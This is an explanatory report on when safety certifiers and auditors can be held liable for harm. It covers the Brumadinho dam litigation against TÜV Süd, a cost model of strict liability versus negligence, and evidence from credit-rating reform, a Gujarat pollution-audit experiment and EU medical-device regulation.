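On 25 January 2019 a dam holding back waste from an iron mine collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil, killing 272 people, counting two unborn children. The mine belonged to the Brazilian company Vale, whose offices and canteen stood directly below the dam. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV Süd, a German company separate from TÜV Rheinland, had certified the dam as stable in September 2018.

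The certificate's scope is much less of an obstacle for these victims than it was at Rana Plaza, because the certificate covered the structure that failed. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a German organisation that supports the victims, also summarises evidence of commercial pressure in its *Factsheet* (2026). Several other firms had refused to certify the dam, and internal emails suggest that TÜV Süd's Brazilian staff feared losing Vale's business if they refused too. Criminal investigators concluded that the Brazilian subsidiary then relaxed its measurement standards so that the dam would reach the required safety factor, the margin by which its strength must exceed the load on it. Vale had not adequately repaired the faults that TÜV Süd's staff had pointed out.

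TÜV Süd denies the allegations of negligence. It says its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time, according to Antenne Bayern's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter*.

More than 1,500 claimants are suing the German parent company in Munich for over €600 million. Parents, children and partners of the dead each want about €680,000, according to *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) by their law firm, Pogust Goodhead. The claimants argue that refusing the certificate would have led to evacuations, public warnings and restrictions on the mine. An attempt to settle failed in 2021.

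A court-appointed expert spent much of the May 2026 hearings explaining Brazilian liability law. The court scheduled further hearings for 2, 3 and 10 December, with two Brazilian engineers and one German engineer as witnesses. The judges mainly want to establish what data the German engineer had and whether he could have used it to judge if the dam was stable. The technical experts had still not delivered their reports by late November, according to *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026). About 200 people have joined a separate employment-law case in Germany.

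The criminal cases have also been slow. Prosecutors in Brazil charged Vale, TÜV Süd's subsidiary and sixteen individuals in February 2020. Claims Journal (2021) reported that the homicide charges covered five TÜV Süd workers, and that the company had stopped offering dam safety inspections. Brazilian courts argued until December 2022 about which of them should try the case. Hearings began only in February 2026 and are scheduled to run until May 2027.

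Defendants are still trying to stop the Brazilian prosecutions. *Tragédia de Brumadinho* (Carneiro, 2026) reported that the Superior Court of Justice, one of the country's highest courts, rejected such requests in June. Vale's former chief executive, Fábio Schvartsman, then asked the Supreme Court to end the two cases against him, according to *Ex-Vale aciona STF para trancar ações por Brumadinho* (Campos, 2026).

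Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV Süd manager since 2019 but have not decided whether to charge him. They have until January 2029 to decide, according to ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*.

### Subcontractors and subsidiaries

RINA and PrimusLabs used subcontractors, and TÜV Süd worked through a subsidiary. Victims usually want to sue the larger firm, because the local one may not have enough money to compensate them. Verbruggen argues that audit firms can be responsible for the negligence of their employees, contractors and foreign subsidiaries, which would give them a reason to choose and supervise local auditors carefully.

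This is too optimistic about contractors. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), one of the cases he cites, the UK Supreme Court held that the bank was not liable for alleged sexual assaults by a doctor it had hired to examine job applicants, because the doctor was in business on his own account. A victim of a bad audit might do better to argue that the certifier was itself careless in choosing or supervising its subcontractor. The victim could also claim that the certifier owed them a duty it could not pass on to anyone else, as some scholars have argued for social auditors.

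A parent company is not automatically liable for its subsidiary either. Glinski and Rott cite *Chandler v Cape*, an English decision that a parent can be responsible for the health and safety of its subsidiary's employees in some circumstances. The Rana Plaza victims compared Loblaws to such a parent. The Court of Appeal rejected the comparison because Loblaws had little control over the factories, was in a different business and knew no more about structural safety than the factories' operators did, according to Apparel Insider's *Canadian court dismisses Rana Plaza class action*.

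TÜV Süd's parent company seems more likely to be liable under those criteria, because it is in the same business as its subsidiary and may have had the relevant expertise. This may be why the German engineer's knowledge matters so much in the Munich case, although the judges must decide the question under Brazilian law.

### Foreign law and time limits

Victims often sue where the auditor or its client has its headquarters, but they usually cannot choose that country's law. Under EU rules, a court generally applies the law of the country where the damage occurred. The Ontario courts likewise applied the law of Bangladesh.

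Glinski and Rott think the German doctrine of contracts that protect third parties could fit an auditor hired by a factory owner, because an employer is responsible for its workers' well-being. However, legal scholars treat claims under the doctrine as tort claims when deciding which country's law applies, so injured Pakistani workers suing in Germany would normally have to rely on Pakistani law instead.

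Foreign law can also impose a shorter time limit. The Rana Plaza victims sued about two years after the collapse. Under Bangladeshi law, that was too late for everyone who had been an adult at the time, as the Ontario Bar Association's *The Rana Plaza Class Action* explains. Those who had been children sued in time, but the courts rejected their claims because the defendants had owed them no duty.

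Foreign law sometimes helps the victims. An English court applied Brazilian law to the collapse of another dam and held the mining company BHP strictly liable, according to Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse*. The court added that BHP would also have been liable for negligence. In May 2026 the Court of Appeal refused BHP permission to appeal. But BHP part-owned the company that ran the dam, so the judgment does not show that Brazilian law would treat a certifier the same way.

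### The auditor's lack of control

Auditors can reply that they do not run the site and cannot make anyone repair it. Verbruggen accepts that the audited company is primarily responsible for safety. He contrasts auditors with the architect in *Clay v. Crump* (1964), whose contract put him in charge of supervising the building site and who therefore owed a duty to a workman injured by a collapsing wall. An auditor's contract usually leaves responsibility for safety with the audited company, and often requires that company to reimburse the auditor for any damages that result from the company's violations.

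Verbruggen supports this view with *Marc Rich*, in which the House of Lords called the ship surveyor's role subsidiary to the owner's, but he acknowledges that the case is weak authority where people have been hurt.

He finds a stronger basis for liability in cases where the defendant took on responsibility for a danger someone else created. The British Boxing Board of Control owed a duty to Michael Watson because it controlled the medical precautions at his fight and claimed to put boxers' safety first. A motor-sports association that licensed a racing circuit and advised on its safety barriers owed a duty to a driver who died there. The British research council that failed to test Bangladeshi water for arsenic owed no duty, because it had no control over the water supply.

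A factory or farm auditor falls between the boxing board and the research council, because it does not run the site but can withhold a certificate. In Verbruggen's view, its duty therefore depends mainly on the audit contract, including the standards and procedures the contract refers to. This fits the Rana Plaza ruling well and suggests that the Ali Enterprises victims had a stronger claim. But it also lets the companies buying and selling an audit reduce the protection of workers who had no part in negotiating the contract, unless legislation sets a minimum.

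The auditors' reply is most convincing when a business could easily have operated without the certificate. Jensen Farms needed its certificate to sell melons, and the Brumadinho claimants say that the mine depended on TÜV Süd's. In such cases the auditor has considerable control over whether anyone is exposed to the danger, even if it doesn't run the farm or mine. The reply also leaves part of the complaint unanswered, because victims can argue that the auditor carelessly told people the dam was safe, even if it did nothing to make the dam unstable.

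Following normal industry practice is often enough to show reasonable care, but not always. In *Watson*, the boxing board argued that no other boxing authority in the world had stricter rules, and the court still found its precautions inadequate.

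## How does the threat of liability change a certifier's choices?

The threat of liability makes a certifier more careful only if the damages it expects to avoid are larger than the cost of the extra work. In a simple model with invented figures, a certifier that expects to pay just over 4 per cent of the harm has reason to be rigorous. But a certifier whose assets are small compared with the harm never has that reason, because a court cannot take more than the certifier owns.

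Legal scholars call certifiers, auditors and similar third parties gatekeepers, because they can block misconduct by refusing to approve a client. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold such parties liable for wrongs they did not commit but might have prevented. Huang's University of Chicago dissertation summarises Kraakman's conditions: the gatekeeper must be able to stop the misconduct, be able to do so more cheaply than the state, and already have some incentive to try. A product certifier usually meets the first condition, since it can withhold the certificate, and often the second, since it already has the maker's file. The third is more doubtful, because the maker pays the certifier's fee.

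### When rigor pays

Suppose 5 per cent of the products a certifier examines are dangerous, and each dangerous product it approves does $50 million of harm. A light check costs the certifier $20,000 and catches 20 per cent of the dangerous products, while a rigorous check costs $80,000 and catches 80 per cent. Safe products always pass.

With light checks, 4 per cent of all products examined are dangerous but still get a certificate, so the expected harm is $2 million per examination. Rigorous checks reduce the share to 1 per cent and the expected harm to $500,000. They cost $60,000 more but prevent $1.5 million of expected harm, so anyone who had to bear both the cost and the harm would choose them.

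The certifier bears all of the cost but only a share, k, of the harm. The share is less than the whole because victims may never sue, may lose, or may recover only part of their losses. If they win full damages in one case out of ten and nothing in the rest, k is 10 per cent.

If the certifier owes victims no duty, k is zero and rigor is never profitable. The House of Lords ruled that ship surveyors owe no such duty to cargo owners.

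Under strict liability, a light check costs the certifier $20,000 plus k times $2 million, and a rigorous one costs $80,000 plus k times $500,000. The rigorous check is cheaper when k times $1.5 million exceeds $60,000, that is, when k is above 4 per cent.

Under a negligence rule, a rigorous certifier pays no damages even if it misses something, so its total cost is $80,000. A careless certifier's cost is still $20,000 plus k times $2 million. Rigor is now cheaper when k is above 3 per cent.

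Negligence has the lower threshold but isn't necessarily the better deterrent, because k, the share of the harm that the certifier pays for, will usually be lower too. Suppose a certifier would pay for 5 per cent of the harm under strict liability, but half of the victims could not prove that it was careless. Under negligence it would pay for only 2.5 per cent, and it would choose the light check.

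The negligence threshold also depends on how courts treat causation. A careless certifier can argue that a rigorous check would have missed some of the same faulty products (one in four, in the model). If courts cut damages by a quarter to reflect this, the threshold rises to 4 per cent. If a victim only has to show that a rigorous check would probably have found the fault, every victim succeeds and the threshold stays at 3 per cent.

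Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, made similar simplifications when comparing the two rules. He looked only at incentives, and assumed that the parties care about average outcomes rather than risk and that the legal system costs nothing to run. Real litigation is expensive, and much of the expense comes from proving carelessness, which is one reason some scholars prefer strict liability for gatekeepers.

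### When the certifier cannot pay

A party is judgment-proof if it cannot fully pay the damages it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this problem with a model of accidents. PIP was judgment-proof, and a small certifier can easily be as well.

Suppose the certifier has $1 million in assets and no insurance. Its assets equal only 2 per cent of the harm from one dangerous product, so k cannot exceed 2 per cent, which is below both thresholds. Even if victims always sue and win, rigor reduces the certifier's expected damages by only $30,000 under strict liability and $40,000 under negligence, and neither saving covers the extra $60,000 cost.

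| Rule | Cost of light check | Cost of rigorous check | Rigor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | $20,000 | $80,000 | Never |
| Strict liability | $20,000 + k × $2 million | $80,000 + k × $500,000 | If k is above 4% |
| Negligence | $20,000 + k × $2 million | $80,000 | If k is above 3% |
| Strict liability, $1 million in assets | At most $60,000 | At most $90,000 | Never |
| Negligence, $1 million in assets | At most $60,000 | $80,000 | Never |

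If victims always won their cases, the certifier would need more than $2 million in assets for rigor to be profitable under strict liability, or more than $1.5 million under negligence. If victims won half the time, these amounts would double.

These figures are also too low for a busy certifier, because the same assets have to cover all its certificates. A certifier that examines 100 products has about a 98 per cent chance of approving at least one dangerous product with light checks, and a 63 per cent chance with rigorous ones. If it has only $1 million to lose, checking every product rigorously would reduce its expected damages under strict liability by about $350,000 but cost an extra $6 million.

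Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish a cap on what a defendant can pay from a proportional reduction in what it expects to pay, such as when some victims never sue. If only half of the victims sue, a court could restore the certifier's incentive to take care by doubling the damages, but this doesn't help if the original award would already take everything the certifier has.

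A lack of assets also affects who enters the business. Shavell (2005) points out that people who cannot pay for the harm they might cause take too little care and also engage in the risky activity too often. For certifiers, this suggests that firms with little to lose will find the work more attractive than well-capitalised firms will, and can charge less for it.

Economists have not settled whether strict liability or negligence works better against judgment-proof defendants. According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, strict liability produces more care if care costs money, but negligence can produce more if care is effort and the defendant dislikes risk. A certifier's care is mostly paid staff time. In the model, the choice of rule makes no difference, because a certifier with $1 million chooses the light check under both.

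### Reputation and departing clients

A certifier might be rigorous even without the threat of liability, to protect its reputation. It has many clients, and if it wrongly certifies one product, it could lose business from all the others in the resulting scandal. Stephen Choi argued in *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers* that contracts alone should often give certifiers adequate incentives to screen accurately.

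In the model, rigor reduces the chance of approving a dangerous product by three percentage points. Reputation alone therefore justifies the extra $60,000 only if each such failure would cost the certifier more than $2 million in future profits. The risk of losing future profits could also help with the judgment-proof problem, because a firm with $1 million in the bank and a business worth another $2 million has more to lose than its cash.

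Partnoy (2001) objected in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* that a reputation is an asset like any other, and that a firm may rationally use it up if the profits are high enough. He asked why we should assume that a gatekeeper won't mislead buyers when that is profitable, if we expect its client to do so. Reputation is a particularly weak constraint when outsiders cannot tell a bad certificate from a good one even afterwards, or when a single client provides much of the firm's income. It also does little to restrain employees whose bonuses depend on this year's profits.

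Legal requirements can also weaken a certifier's incentive to protect its reputation. Partnoy argues that the testing company UL prospered on its reputation in its early decades, but that regulation later became an important source of its business. He found more than a hundred provisions in US federal regulations that referred to UL. He called this privilege a "regulatory license", meaning that manufacturers need the certificate to satisfy the law and so will keep buying it even if they think less of the certifier. He did not claim that UL's certificates were inaccurate. If the model is right, making certificates compulsory without also making certifiers liable could remove the reputational incentive without adding a legal one.

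New firms have no reputation to lose, and Langenbucher observes that a new AI assessor might rationally try to win clients with overly positive certificates. An established audit firm does have a reputation to protect, Langenbucher adds, but it may also want to sell consulting services to the same client.

A certifier can also lose clients by being strict. Suppose rigor drives one client in ten to a more lenient rival, and each client is worth $300,000 in future profits. The expected loss is $30,000 per examination, which raises the extra cost of rigor from $60,000 to $90,000. The threshold for k rises to 6 per cent under strict liability and 4.5 per cent under negligence.

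The public can also lose the benefit of rigorous checks when clients leave. Suppose a rigorous certifier refuses four of every five dangerous products, and the makers of those four all go to a rival whose light check catches only one of them. The other three still reach the market. The rigorous certifier has protected itself from liability, but as many people get hurt as if it had been as lenient as its rival. Liability therefore has to reach lenient certifiers too.

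### Insurance

Insurance can compensate victims when the certifier's own assets are too small. Its effect on the certifier's care depends on how the insurer sets the premium.

For example, a certifier under strict liability has full insurance and a k of 10 per cent. If it pays a flat premium of $100,000 however it works, a light check costs it $120,000 including the premium and a rigorous one costs $180,000, so it chooses the light check. If the insurer can observe its methods and charges for the actual risk, the premium is $200,000 for light checks and $50,000 for rigorous ones. The totals are then $220,000 and $130,000, so the certifier chooses the rigorous check.

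Shavell similarly concludes in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment Proof Problem* that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe it and to reduce care if they cannot. It can also keep firms with few assets out of the market, including some whose work would be useful.

A judgment-proof certifier has little reason to buy much insurance voluntarily. If it has $1 million in assets and a one-in-ten chance of losing a case, the light check exposes it to an expected loss of only $4,000 per examination. It will not pay $200,000, or even $50,000, to insure victims against losses it would never have to cover.

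Partnoy warns that letting gatekeepers insure all of their risks would eliminate deterrence. That is too strong if premiums reflect the risk, but to set such premiums, insurers would need to inspect the certifier's work closely enough to know which checks it does. He also notes that investment banks rarely pay for securities fraud themselves because their clients usually agree to reimburse them for damages. Such agreements are less useful to a product certifier, since victims tend to sue it when its client is bankrupt.

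### Fixing the certifier's share

Partnoy's own proposal, which he calls modified strict liability, would set something close to k in advance. Gatekeepers in financial markets would pay a share of any fraud damages their client pays, even if they had been careful. Each gatekeeper would agree on its percentage with the client and publish it. The law would set a minimum, perhaps the gatekeeper's fee or between 1 and 5 per cent of the damages.

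The model's threshold falls within that range. At 1 per cent, a light check costs the certifier $40,000 and a rigorous one $85,000, so it stays lenient. At 5 per cent, a light check costs $120,000 and a rigorous one $105,000, so it becomes rigorous.

Partnoy's proposal has a weakness for certified products because it sets the gatekeeper's share as a percentage of what the client actually pays, and a bankrupt maker may pay almost nothing. To apply it to a case like PIP, lawmakers would have to base the percentage on the victims' losses instead. But 5 per cent of the estimated €6 billion in losses in that case is €300 million, which could bankrupt many certifiers.

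The legal scholar John Coffee preferred to cap liability at a multiple of the gatekeeper's annual revenue from the client, for example ten times, partly because this would cause fewer bankruptcies. A certifier that earned $100,000 from the maker would then risk at most $1 million, so rigor would never be profitable in the model. Partnoy's main objection, in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (2004), is that such a cap ignores the size of the harm, so gatekeepers would take too much care over small frauds and too little over large ones. Both scholars rejected unlimited strict liability, which Partnoy thought would make gatekeeping unprofitable.

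### Honest clients who leave

Hamdani's *Gatekeeper Liability* (2003) warned that higher liability can drive away honest clients before dishonest ones. Gatekeepers raise their fees to cover the damages they expect to pay, and if they can't tell honest clients from dishonest ones, they have to charge everyone the same.

Suppose k is 10 per cent under strict liability and the certifier is rigorous. A safe product never costs it any damages. A dangerous one has a 20 per cent chance of being certified, so each dangerous product costs the certifier $1 million on average. The certifier doesn't know in advance which products are dangerous, so it adds $50,000 to every fee, and safe makers subsidise dangerous ones. If half of the safe makers leave, the share of dangerous products rises from 5 to 9.5 per cent, and the surcharge has to rise to about $95,000. More safe makers may then leave, and the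 market could unravel.

Hamdani also recognised that liability makes gatekeepers monitor their clients and stop some misconduct, so the overall effect could still be good. Partnoy adds that a gatekeeper may see warning signs that justify charging a particular client more, even if it cannot prove fraud.

The problem also arises only if makers know that their own products are dangerous. PIP's managers knew, but a maker with an undiscovered design fault would be as reluctant to pay the surcharge as any other maker. In the model, certifiers add no surcharge under negligence, because a rigorous certifier never pays damages. This is an advantage of negligence, provided that courts can recognise rigor.

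### Defensive certification

A certifier facing liability can check more carefully or accept the risk of a bad check, but it can also try to avoid being held liable. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, notes that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing.

The cheapest option is often to certify less. Excluding a hazard that causes half of the harm halves the certifier's expected damages at almost no cost. If the rigorous check still costs as much, it is then worth paying for under strict liability only when k is above 8 per cent. A certifier that chose the rigorous check when k was 6 per cent would switch to the light one, and nobody would examine the excluded hazard. American courts have allowed such limits, as in the asbestos case against UL. Partnoy describes a similar habit among law firms, which spend countless hours investigating a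 share issue and then give very narrow opinions about it. Disclaimers are less reliable protection against claims by injured outsiders.

Certifiers can also protect themselves with paperwork. Partnoy writes that lawyers and accountants have helped to define about fifty steps that count as due diligence, and must follow them or risk losing their defence, whether or not they find them useful. Suppose a certifier could spend $40,000 on a check that catches no more than the light check but looks careful to a judge. Under negligence, it would always prefer this to a rigorous check, and would prefer it to the light check once k was above 1 per cent. Under strict liability, the paperwork would be a waste of money. This is probably the model's best argument for strict liability, and it is strongest where judges find the technical work hard to assess.

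Some certifiers may demand too much testing when the maker pays for it, because they gain from any reduction in their own liability, however small. If k is 10 per cent, a certifier reduces its expected liability by $10,000 by demanding a test that costs the maker $200,000 and prevents only $100,000 of expected harm. Competition for clients limits such demands, as does the risk that a client will sue for breach of contract.

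If every certifier has to be rigorous and passes on the additional $60,000, makers pay for work that prevents $1.5 million of harm, so higher fees do not mean that liability has failed. But if clients will not pay enough to cover the work and the remaining liability, certifiers leave the business, as TÜV Süd did with dam inspections after Brumadinho. If certification is optional, makers can then sell their products unchecked, and the expected harm rises to $2.5 million per product. If it is compulsory, safe products disappear from the market along with dangerous ones.

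### The assumptions that matter most

The model assumes that the certifier knows k, cares only about its average profit and chooses between two fixed levels of care. It also leaves out products that are wrongly refused certification. Relaxing these assumptions would change the thresholds, but probably not the basic pattern. Four other assumptions matter more.

One is that courts can tell rigorous work from paperwork, without which the 3 per cent threshold for negligence means very little.

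Another assumption is that a rigorous check is effective even when the maker is dishonest. If it caught only 30 per cent of dangerous products, it would prevent $250,000 of harm instead of $1.5 million, and k would have to exceed 24 per cent under strict liability. Under negligence, the threshold would still be 3 per cent if courts ignored causation, because certifiers would do the rigorous check to escape liability even if it rarely found anything.

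The model also assumes the certifier pays damages immediately, but victims may not discover the harm for years and then face a long lawsuit. If the certifier pays ten years later and discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year, the thresholds rise to about 10 per cent under strict liability and 8 per cent under negligence.

The size of the harm relative to the certifier's assets matters most. Suppose only one product in a thousand is dangerous, but each dangerous one does $2.5 billion of harm. The expected harm and the thresholds of 4 and 3 per cent stay the same. But even if victims always won, a certifier under strict liability would now need more than $100 million in assets or insurance, instead of $2 million, before rigor saved it money on a single product.

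## What has made auditors stricter in practice?

In an Indian experiment, pollution auditors reported far more honestly once their clients could no longer choose or pay them and independent inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The evidence that liability improves auditing is weaker. After the United States made credit-rating agencies easier to sue in 2010, they gave corporate bonds lower ratings, but investors seemed to learn less from their downgrades. The European Union reacted to the PIP scandal by supervising notified bodies more closely and asking them to make surprise visits. It may soon limit those visits to cases where there is a specific concern.

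### Liability: rating agencies after 2010

Companies that issue bonds pay agencies such as Moody's to rate them, much as makers pay certifiers. In 2007 and 2008 many complex securities with high ratings defaulted, and Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Agencies had long argued that their ratings were opinions and therefore free speech. Before the Act, an investor suing an agency had to prove that it knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was accurate. Under the Act, it is enough that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. The Act also made it easier for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, to punish agencies.

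Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, tested whether these changes improved ratings. The threat of lawsuits might have made agencies do more research. But an agency was much more likely to be sued when a bond it had called safe defaulted than when a company it had rated low stayed solvent, so it could protect itself by lowering its ratings, whatever its analysts thought of the companies.

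The researchers compared corporate bond ratings issued from 2006 until the Act with those issued between July 2010 and May 2012. They also looked separately at the industries where Fitch, a rival of Moody's and Standard & Poor's, had the smallest market share. The two larger agencies face less competition there, so they have more future profit to lose from a damaged reputation.

| Change after the Act | All industries | Industries where Fitch was weakest |
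|---|---|---|
| Odds of a speculative-grade rating | 1.19 times higher | 2.27 times higher |
| Odds of a false warning | 1.84 times higher | 8.21 times higher |
| Average fall in bond price after a downgrade | From 1.023% to 0.654% | Smaller by 1.083 points |
| Average fall in share price after a downgrade | From 2.461% to 1.248% | Smaller by 2.976 points |

Dimitrov and colleagues counted a speculative-grade rating, which means the agency sees a substantial risk of default, as a false warning if the bond did not default within a year. Bond prices reacted to upgrades as much as before. The researchers concluded that agencies had become more protective of their reputations, and that investors had noticed and were discounting the downgrades.

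Most speculative-grade bonds survive any given year, so an agency that lowers its ratings will give more false warnings by this definition even if its judgement is sound. The weaker reactions to downgrades are therefore better evidence that ratings had become less useful. But the financial crisis could have caused some of the weakening, since an earlier study had found that investors trusted corporate ratings less immediately after 2008. The researchers controlled for the state of the economy and found that the changes grew as the Act became more certain to pass, which makes the crisis a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

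Among other changes, the Act made private lawsuits easier and let the SEC suspend or revoke an agency's registration for a whole class of securities if its ratings were inaccurate. An agency that became cautious in 2011 may therefore have feared the SEC more than lawsuits from investors. The study covers only corporate bonds, and the researchers warned that their results might not apply to the complex securities that had caused the crisis.

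Later work reached a different conclusion about the effect on accuracy. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2022), in *Regulation, asset complexity, and the informativeness of credit ratings*, also measured how market prices reacted to rating changes, but accounted for the complexity of the rated assets. They found that the Act's effect depended on this complexity, and that ratings became more informative in some cases. An average across all bonds can hide such differences. The result also fits the idea that liability makes an examiner more careful only where the extra care takes little enough work to be worthwhile.

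Other researchers looked at how companies responded. According to Huang, Svec and Wu (2019), in *Regulatory Reform, Multiple Credit Ratings and the Quality of the Corporate Information*, companies became less likely to ask for a third rating, usually from Fitch, and the third ratings they got had much less influence on the market. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less than similar companies with no rating. They attribute this to fear of a further downgrade. If they are right, making examiners more cautious harmed some of the companies they examined, including sound ones.

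Another part of the Act gives more direct evidence about liability. It made agencies liable as experts for errors in the official documents that accompany a new bond issue, if those documents quoted their ratings. The agencies refused to let issuers quote the ratings. The market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the rule for those securities. It kept the rule for corporate bonds, but the agencies avoided liability by continuing to refuse permission. Theory predicts this defensive behaviour when an examiner can escape liability by saying less. The agencies responded quickly and showed no sign of considering more careful work instead.

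However, pressure on rating agencies has not always backfired. Dimitrov and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Cheng and Neamtiu, which found that agencies downgraded companies sooner and rated them more accurately after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Congress passed the law after Enron and WorldCom collapsed, when the agencies faced heavy criticism and possible stricter regulation.

### Pay and selection: pollution auditors in Gujarat

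Several studies of rating agencies suggest that an examiner's judgement suffers when its income depends on the client. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team rated packages of debt more accurately than its team that dealt with clients. Becker and Milbourn found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's produced worse ratings where Fitch competed with them more strongly.

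None of these researchers could assign examiners to clients at random, so other differences between the agencies or markets might explain part of what they found. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that assigned auditors to clients at random in Gujarat, a heavily industrialised Indian state.

Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors since 1996. An auditor visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and fresh approval every two years, a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to practise. But the factory chose and paid the auditor, and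 some factories could buy a report for $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the measurements. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

The experiment ran for two years and covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. 3ie, an organisation that funds and publishes evaluations of development policy, gives the number in the reformed system as 233. The researchers chose these at random and changed four things:

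- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central pool at a fixed rate, which covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
- They sent engineers from an independent agency to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

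The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the same engineers measured pollution at a random sample of those factories too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution levels.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of the audit reports falsely put pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because auditors thought very low readings would look suspicious. Under the reformed system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, a drop of about 80 per cent. Auditors under the old system understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the reform reduced that understatement by 50 to 70 per cent.

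The same auditors often worked in both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports from the two systems, the difference remained. Auditors reported accurately for some factories and misreported for others during the same period, depending on who had hired them and whether anyone might check their work. The reform therefore did not work merely by attracting more honest people.

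Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group about six months after the last audit, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories risked the most from an accurate report. Honest auditing would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had ignored the results.

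The main weakness of the experiment is that every factory in the reformed group got the whole package, so a government that wants to copy only one part, such as the random assignment of auditors, can't tell how much that part would achieve. The researchers have some evidence that the accuracy payments in the second year helped, but it does not come from a randomized comparison. Higher pay alone might have done little. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonably high chance of an audit.

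They also caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. The old system in Gujarat was unusually bad, and some auditors apparently took no measurements at all. The same reform would have less to correct in a market where most auditors already do the work.

Even so, the old rules are informative because they resemble safeguards people often suggest for auditors elsewhere. Gujarat already barred firms from auditing the same client for more than three years, and threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their licence. Neither rule prevented widespread false reporting, since a factory could replace its auditor with another who was willing to misreport, and the regulator rarely checked the readings. The threat of damages has the same problem if victims seldom discover that a certifier was careless.

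### Supervision: Europe after the PIP scandal

The European Union concentrated on supervising notified bodies and did not change who chooses or pays them. The European Commission says it launched an action plan with the member states in 2012 that tightened controls under the existing law while they prepared a new one.

On 24 September 2013 the European Commission adopted a non-binding recommendation and a binding regulation. Under the recommendation, as MedTech Intelligence quotes it, notified bodies should visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every three years. They should also refuse to sign a contract with a manufacturer unless they can enter the premises of all its critical subcontractors and crucial suppliers. The regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013* (2013), required the national authorities that designate notified bodies to inspect those bodies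 on site, review samples of their files and watch some of their audits, at least once a year in some cases.

National authorities also had to let officials from the Commission and other member states join their assessments of notified bodies. By April 2014 these teams had carried out five mandatory joint assessments, one of which had led to a negative decision, according to FDAnews' *Report Shows Strides in Implementing EU Joint Action Plan on Devices*. That suggests some national authorities had been too lenient. But five assessments are too few to estimate how many notified bodies were inadequate, especially if the teams started with those that worried them most.

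The effect of the surprise visits was even less clear. A June 2014 statement on the action plan, reproduced by EU Reporter, said that notified bodies had started making them or were about to. The statement also said there was no reliable information on how many visits had taken place or what effect they had, according to WiredGov's *Restoring confidence in medical devices*.

The new law, the Medical Device Regulation, came into effect on 26 May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. It set stricter rules for designating and supervising notified bodies, and required manufacturers to provide better clinical evidence, including for devices already on sale. The European Commission admits in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) that very few notified bodies were ready at the start, which created bottlenecks for manufacturers that needed certificates.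 The EU extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, because it feared hospitals would run short of essential devices. By December 2025, authorities had designated 51 notified bodies under the regulation.

Slow designation of certifiers, unprepared manufacturers and the need to recertify existing devices all contributed to the delays, as well as stricter inspections. Lawmakers who require certificates for a product therefore need enough approved certifiers before the requirement takes effect, or they may have to postpone it.

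In its own evaluation, the Commission found that the regulation was making devices safer and the system more transparent, but often at disproportionate expense. The safety finding deserves some caution because the Commission also found that incomplete and unevenly assessed clinical evidence limited its ability to show that the regulation was meeting its safety objectives. The new rules also applied to all notified bodies in the EU, so there is no obvious comparison group.

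### The proposal to cut surprise visits

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to relax many of the rules. These are the main changes to inspections:

| | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise visits to manufacturers | Routine | Only for a specific reason |
| Regular surveillance audits | Every year | Every two years if nothing suggests a safety problem |
| Place of audit | Usually on site | Remote audit possible where justified |
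| Certificates | Expire after at most five years | Usually no expiry, with periodic reviews |
| Supervision of notified bodies | Full reassessment every five years | Joint teams take part in monitoring at least every two years |

The proposal would thus reduce inspections of manufacturers and involve more outside experts in checking the notified bodies. The European Commission argues that the present rules are too expensive and unpredictable, particularly for small companies, which make up about 90 per cent of the industry. It fears that manufacturers will stop selling some devices, especially innovative ones and those for small groups of patients, and that patients will suffer as a result. It estimates that the simplifications would save more than €3 billion a year.

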